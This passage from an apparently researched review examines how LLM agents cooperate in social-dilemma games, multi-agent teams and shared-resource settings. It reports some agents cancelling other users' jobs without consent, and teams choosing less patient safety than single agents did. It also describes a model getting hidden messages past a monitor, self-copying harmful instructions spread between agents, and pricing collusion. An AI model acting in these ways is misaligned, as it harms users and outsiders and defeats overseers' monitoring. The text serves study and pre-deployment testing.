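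The ranking of the models does not carry over to newer versions or other games. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models that Zúñiga Bolívar tested. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* reports lasting cooperation with GPT-4o among 50 agents that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma on networks and inherited prompts over 100 generations. GPT-4o may have done better there than in the donor game because partners in a repeated game can reward each other directly.

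### What inheritance shows about turnover

Vallinder and Hughes replaced half the population nine times. In the successful Claude runs, cooperation increased over these replacements, which is good evidence that written advice can carry cooperation from one set of agents to the next.

This is much weaker evidence that cooperation would survive the arrival of strangers. The newcomers had all read the survivors' strategies and were copies of the same model. They replaced the poorest half of the agents rather than a random half. Resources and records were reset in each generation, so no newcomer joined a game in progress. The study also had no comparison group of newcomers who received no advice.

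The changes may also have a cause other than selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model might shift strategies in one direction whenever it rewrites them. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility and propose testing new strategies against an unchanging population.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such a drift might be. In this market, 20 Claude agents solved arithmetic problems, and rewritten copies of successful agents' prompts replaced those of bankrupt agents. When wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a control without payments, the researchers removed agents at random, and accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. This drift was about half as large as the change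 under selection, though it was not statistically significant with ten runs. A similar control in the donor game would replace six agents at random and let the newcomers read the remaining agents' advice.

### Replacing a member during a game

Willis and colleagues also start every game with a new group, so neither study shows how an established group would respond to a newcomer. GPT's two typical programs for the public goods game are simple enough that we can work out that response by hand.

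Suppose 64 agents with the Collective program are cooperating, long before the game ends. Agents with the Selfish program replace them one at a time, several rounds apart, and have no record of earlier rounds. Each newcomer defects for at least two rounds before it cooperates. Selfish agents that arrived earlier respond to the drop in cooperation by also defecting for two rounds. But as long as 32 Collective agents remain, at least half of the group keeps cooperating, and each disruption lasts at most three rounds before everyone cooperates again.

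The 33rd replacement leaves 31 Collective agents. When the earlier Selfish arrivals react to this newcomer, fewer than half of the group cooperates, so the Collective agents stop too and nobody cooperates again. If one Collective agent were brought back, it would cooperate once and then defect from then on, because no other agent had cooperated. In a group of four, the third replacement would have the same effect.

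The group would thus recover from 32 replacements and then fail permanently at the 33rd, and the only warning would be slightly longer disturbances. If the newcomers ran the Collective program instead, they would cooperate from their first round, and the group could replace all its members without any defections.

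## AI agents working in teams and for different users

In the games of Willis and colleagues, an agent can only cooperate or defect, and the rules fix the payoff of each choice. Deployed agents run programs, send messages and spend money for users who give them only a rough idea of what they want. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers still test AI systems in isolation even though these systems will increasingly interact with one another. Aligning each agent with its user doesn't prevent conflict if the users want different things. For example, an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, leaving fewer tables for other people.

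Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate when they shouldn't). Recent experiments with more realistic tasks have found many cases of the first two.

### One agent per user or one agent for everyone

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves all users, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. They used 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models, usually with 20 runs per scenario. These are the results for the two Claude models in three of the settings, with teams whose members could exchange messages:

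| Setting | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a software release | Value of changes included, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

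In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers each ask an agent to run jobs overnight on a shared budget. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), but the budget is 100 million. Teams whose agents couldn't message each other achieved 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

Many members of the larger teams did nothing, whereas members of a textbook commons take too much. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen, so the larger teams had fewer active agents (about 1.6 on average, compared with 2.6). Larger teams' lower scores were also associated with late starts and with spending on jobs that never finished. The scenarios differed between team sizes, so size may not be the only cause.

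GPT-5.6 and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did this about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a good result for the group can hide harm to one user.

Many of the failures had little to do with selfishness. In the release queue, Opus 5 teams did better than the coordinator once the agents knew the release manager's order of priority. Sonnet 5 teams also needed an instruction to drop the last change. In the clinic, success rose to 95.3% with Opus 5 and 91.8% with Sonnet 5 when all agents were told to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. Both figures are higher than the coordinators' results, but the coordinators did not have these instructions.

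In the fourth setting, agents arrange a shared order or trip, and one user has a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did. In 33% to 53% of the team's completed bookings, the agent that made the booking had not yet seen the request, so even an agent willing to cooperate could fail to honour it. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases and blocked each booking until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, this fixed 73% of the cases, compared with 46% in reruns without the block.

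The coordinator has no single user to favour and sees every request, so the comparison does not separate the effect of divided loyalties from that of divided information. The experiments also didn't replace any members or add committed defectors.

### When everyone leaves safety to someone else

Teams can fail even when all their members work for the same user. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders that all ran the same Claude model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting the first target meant catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to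 choose between safety and cost.

The teams usually chose less safety than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 but only 1 to 5 points with the other two models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A small gap on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model will have a small gap on another.

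Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders in emergencies. An agent responsible for one part of a program may never test the whole, and may leave any failure it notices elsewhere for others to fix. Across all models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. The difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

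This estimate depends on labels from another Claude model, which had each run's outcome before it read the transcripts. It had to support every label with a quotation, but seeing the outcome first may still have influenced what it found. In the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Teams did not reliably improve when each coder was responsible for the safety of the whole system, when agents reviewed one another's work, or when they had a group chat. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, helped more. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification was the most reliable remedy, but it still left the Opus 4.6 news teams 8 points behind a single agent.

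A check of the whole system resembles a public good, because one agent does the work and everyone benefits. But no agent gained anything by skipping the check, so this was not a social dilemma. A safety lead is also easiest to appoint when one organisation controls the whole team, and agents that work for different users may have nobody with the authority to appoint one.

### Do cooperation games predict teamwork?

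If games predicted how well agents work together, developers could test teams cheaply. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, had 41 open models play six games. Teams of copies of each model then analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget, in 17,388 runs altogether. The table shows how the reports' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each behaviour, after controls for model size and general ability:

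| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraws more from the pool in a team-production game | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.23 |
| Contributes more to its own group in a public goods game | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.27 |
| Takes more from a shared resource | −0.07 | +0.65 | No clear link |
| Takes more even though its group can punish it | +0.02 | −0.52 | +0.31 |
| Makes more effort when the lowest effort counts | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.10 |

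Models that contributed more in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports, so the results don't support a simple rule that cooperative models make better teams. Only withdrawals in the team-production game had a clear negative link with all three scores. In that game, players pay for what they withdraw, and each gets 20 units if both groups' work is good enough. By the game's formula, it is enough for everyone to withdraw 6 units, which leaves each player with 14, while withdrawing 10 leaves each with 10. High withdrawals are therefore more wasteful than selfish, and waste would also hurt a science team with a limited budget.

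The estimates are probably less certain than they look. The game behaviours differ only between the 41 models, but the analysis treats 3,473 combinations of models and conditions as separate evidence. The two measures of taking from a shared resource also have large, opposite estimated effects on quality, which can happen when two measures are strongly correlated. Kumar and colleagues claim only that behaviour in the games predicts performance, not that cooperative behaviour causes it.

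### Who decided what the agents want?

Anagnou and Salge raise a more basic objection to game experiments. The experimenter usually tells the agents what to value, so the outcome follows largely from the payoffs. For example, Vallinder and Hughes prompt the agents in their donor game to finish with as many units as possible. A deployed purchasing agent might be told only to get a good deal, while its training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent. Neither aim has a point value, so a game with stated payoffs can't show which one the agent will put first.

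The objection has some support, since several of Huynh and colleagues' models played differently when told to care only about cash. But payoffs do not explain everything, because the same donor game led to more generosity with Claude and less with GPT-4o.

Paliskara and colleagues' computing task partly avoids the problem. Users conveyed the importance of their jobs only through deadlines and consequences, and agents never saw the values that determined the score. Models still differed widely in how often their agents cancelled other users' jobs, which suggests that training influenced what the agents treated as acceptable. Games with stated payoffs are therefore more useful for learning which rules make cooperation fragile than for predicting how a particular model will behave when nobody states the payoffs.

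### Web crawlers and code hosts

Automated use already harms some shared resources. Websites that host software code let anyone copy a project with its whole history in one efficient operation, but according to the sites' operators, crawlers that collect training data for language models request the same material page by page. Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl (2026), in *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*, report that this slows down Codeberg, a host run by its members, and takes up its administrators' time. DeVault (2026), in *Changes to SourceHut's terms of service regarding LLMs*, blames crawlers for outages at SourceHut, a small code host.

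Neither gives figures, but *Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) does, for the larger site that hosts the Linux kernel's code. That site receives about 6 million requests for individual code changes every day. Of its 90 processor cores, 14 to 16 only prepare pages for crawlers, which is more than all legitimate uses combined require. The site usually stays fast, and badly designed automated software tests cause most of its outages.

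Blocking individual crawlers worked until they began to arrive from millions of home and mobile addresses, each used for only four or five requests. The site then made visitors' computers solve a small puzzle before showing a page. The crawlers stopped coming for a few months, then returned and solved the puzzle. A harder puzzle kept them out for a few more months, but it also annoyed legitimate users and made their phones warm.

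The crawlers' operators get the data while the hosts pay for the waste, and anonymity protects the operators from retaliation. But these accounts don't show learned cooperation breaking down, because nothing in them suggests the crawlers had ever learned to cooperate.

### Testing mixtures and sizes before release

Willis and colleagues' mixture tests revealed failures that did not appear in small groups, and the sepsis and news tasks show that tests of a single agent can miss failures too. Hammond and colleagues recommend using a variety of models so that they don't all fail in the same way. But groups of different models also need testing, since a single Qwen agent made many of Huynh and colleagues' Gemini groups miss their target.

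A deployer cannot test every group size and mixture of agents. With three kinds of agent, a group of 64 can have 2,145 mixtures. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once with Opus 5 teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario. Games are much faster to run, and all six of Kumar and colleagues' games together took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one science run. A deployer could use games to find sizes and mixtures where behaviour changes abruptly, then run realistic tests around those points.

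Anagnou and Salge suggest reconstructing a moment from a system's logs and replaying it with some of the agents' influence on one another removed. After release, a deployer could use the same method to replace an agent in the replay and see whether the others keep cooperating.

Such tests can favour collusion if they measure only how well the agents do. Sellers that agreed to keep prices high would score very well, so the tests also need to measure the effects on customers and other outsiders.

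### Identities, reputations and contracts

If agents have lasting identities, others can respond to the one that defected without punishing everyone. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of using these identities, as well as two binding arrangements, mediators and contracts. Six language models, told to maximise their own points, played four social dilemmas. A mediator chose actions for all players who delegated to it, and contracts let players promise payments that depended on one another's actions. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

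In the table, 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulated process in which users switch to more successful models:

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Same partners every round | 59% | 99% |
| New partners every round, with their recent actions visible | 32% | Not tested |
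| The same, plus the records of their earlier partners | 23% | Not tested |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In *CoopEval*, reputation increased cooperation, but much less than repeated play with the same partner did. A good reputation had little effect, since agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated with someone else than they did in the first round, when nobody had a record. Adding the records of earlier partners did not help, although the difference is small compared with the uncertainty. Longer chains of records did help Claude agents in the donor game of Vallinder and Hughes. Partners changed from the start in *CoopEval*, so the result does not show what happens when an established group loses a member.

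Someone has to issue identities and stop agents from escaping a bad record by taking a new identity. Without such control, switching identities can be easy, as it is for crawlers that use each address only briefly. Newcomers also need a starting reputation, and the results for Song and colleagues' COOPER agents suggest that it should not be too good. Contracts require enforceable payments, and a mediator is useful only if the agents trust it.

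All these tools could also help a cartel. Identities would show sellers which rival had cut its price, and a contract could pay a rival to keep its price high. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could support such collusion. A platform could reduce the risk by using identities itself but hiding them from competing sellers. It could also inspect contracts. Reading the agents' messages might not be enough to detect collusion. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 got hidden messages past a monitoring model 26% of the time, and weaker models succeeded less often.

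### Keeping groups small

Smaller groups did better in Willis and colleagues' simulations and in the shared computing task, although neither isolates the effect of group size. Kumar and colleagues found no clear effect of group size in their games, but they tested only a narrow range. Large teams can also do well, as the clinic teams with the best instructions did with 17 to 52 agents.

Dividing users into groups helps only if the resource can be divided too. If sixteen researchers form four groups but keep a single budget, the groups may compete for it just as the individuals did. If each group has its own budget, one group may run out of tokens for an urgent job while another has some left over. A deployer would have to compare this loss with the gain from easier cooperation.

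Collusion is also easiest in small groups. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that began to use pricing algorithms. Profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations, compared with 9% across all markets with more than one. A limit on group size that protects a shared budget could therefore raise prices if a platform applied it to sellers.

### What a replacement inherits

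A deployer that replaces an agent can give the new one its predecessor's full history, a summary, advice or nothing. Newcomers in the donor game read successful agents' strategies, and newcomers in Cahyono's study of collusion started without memories, but neither experiment varied what newcomers inherited in a social dilemma. To find out how this choice affects cooperation, researchers would have to give identical newcomers different records and place them in the same established group.

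*The Memory Curse* showed that more memory isn't always better. In *CoopEval*, agents with changing partners cooperated more when they saw fewer past rounds, while agents that kept the same partner cooperated about as much however many past rounds they saw.

Inherited memory can also reveal one user's private information to another or preserve false information. Hammond and colleagues describe attacks in which harmful instructions copy themselves from agent to agent, and others in which false information persists in stored documents. A newcomer given all of the inherited memory would also receive any harmful instructions and false information it contained.

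As a compromise, a new agent could receive the group's rules, unfinished tasks and promises to users, but not its predecessor's conversations or judgements of other agents. It would then learn what the group expects without being led to retaliate for old defections, though it could also be easier to exploit because it would have no record of who had defected. Written rules can be collusive, so someone outside the group would need to check them before each handover. If collusion has already begun, replacing one agent may not be enough to end it, as Cahyono found.
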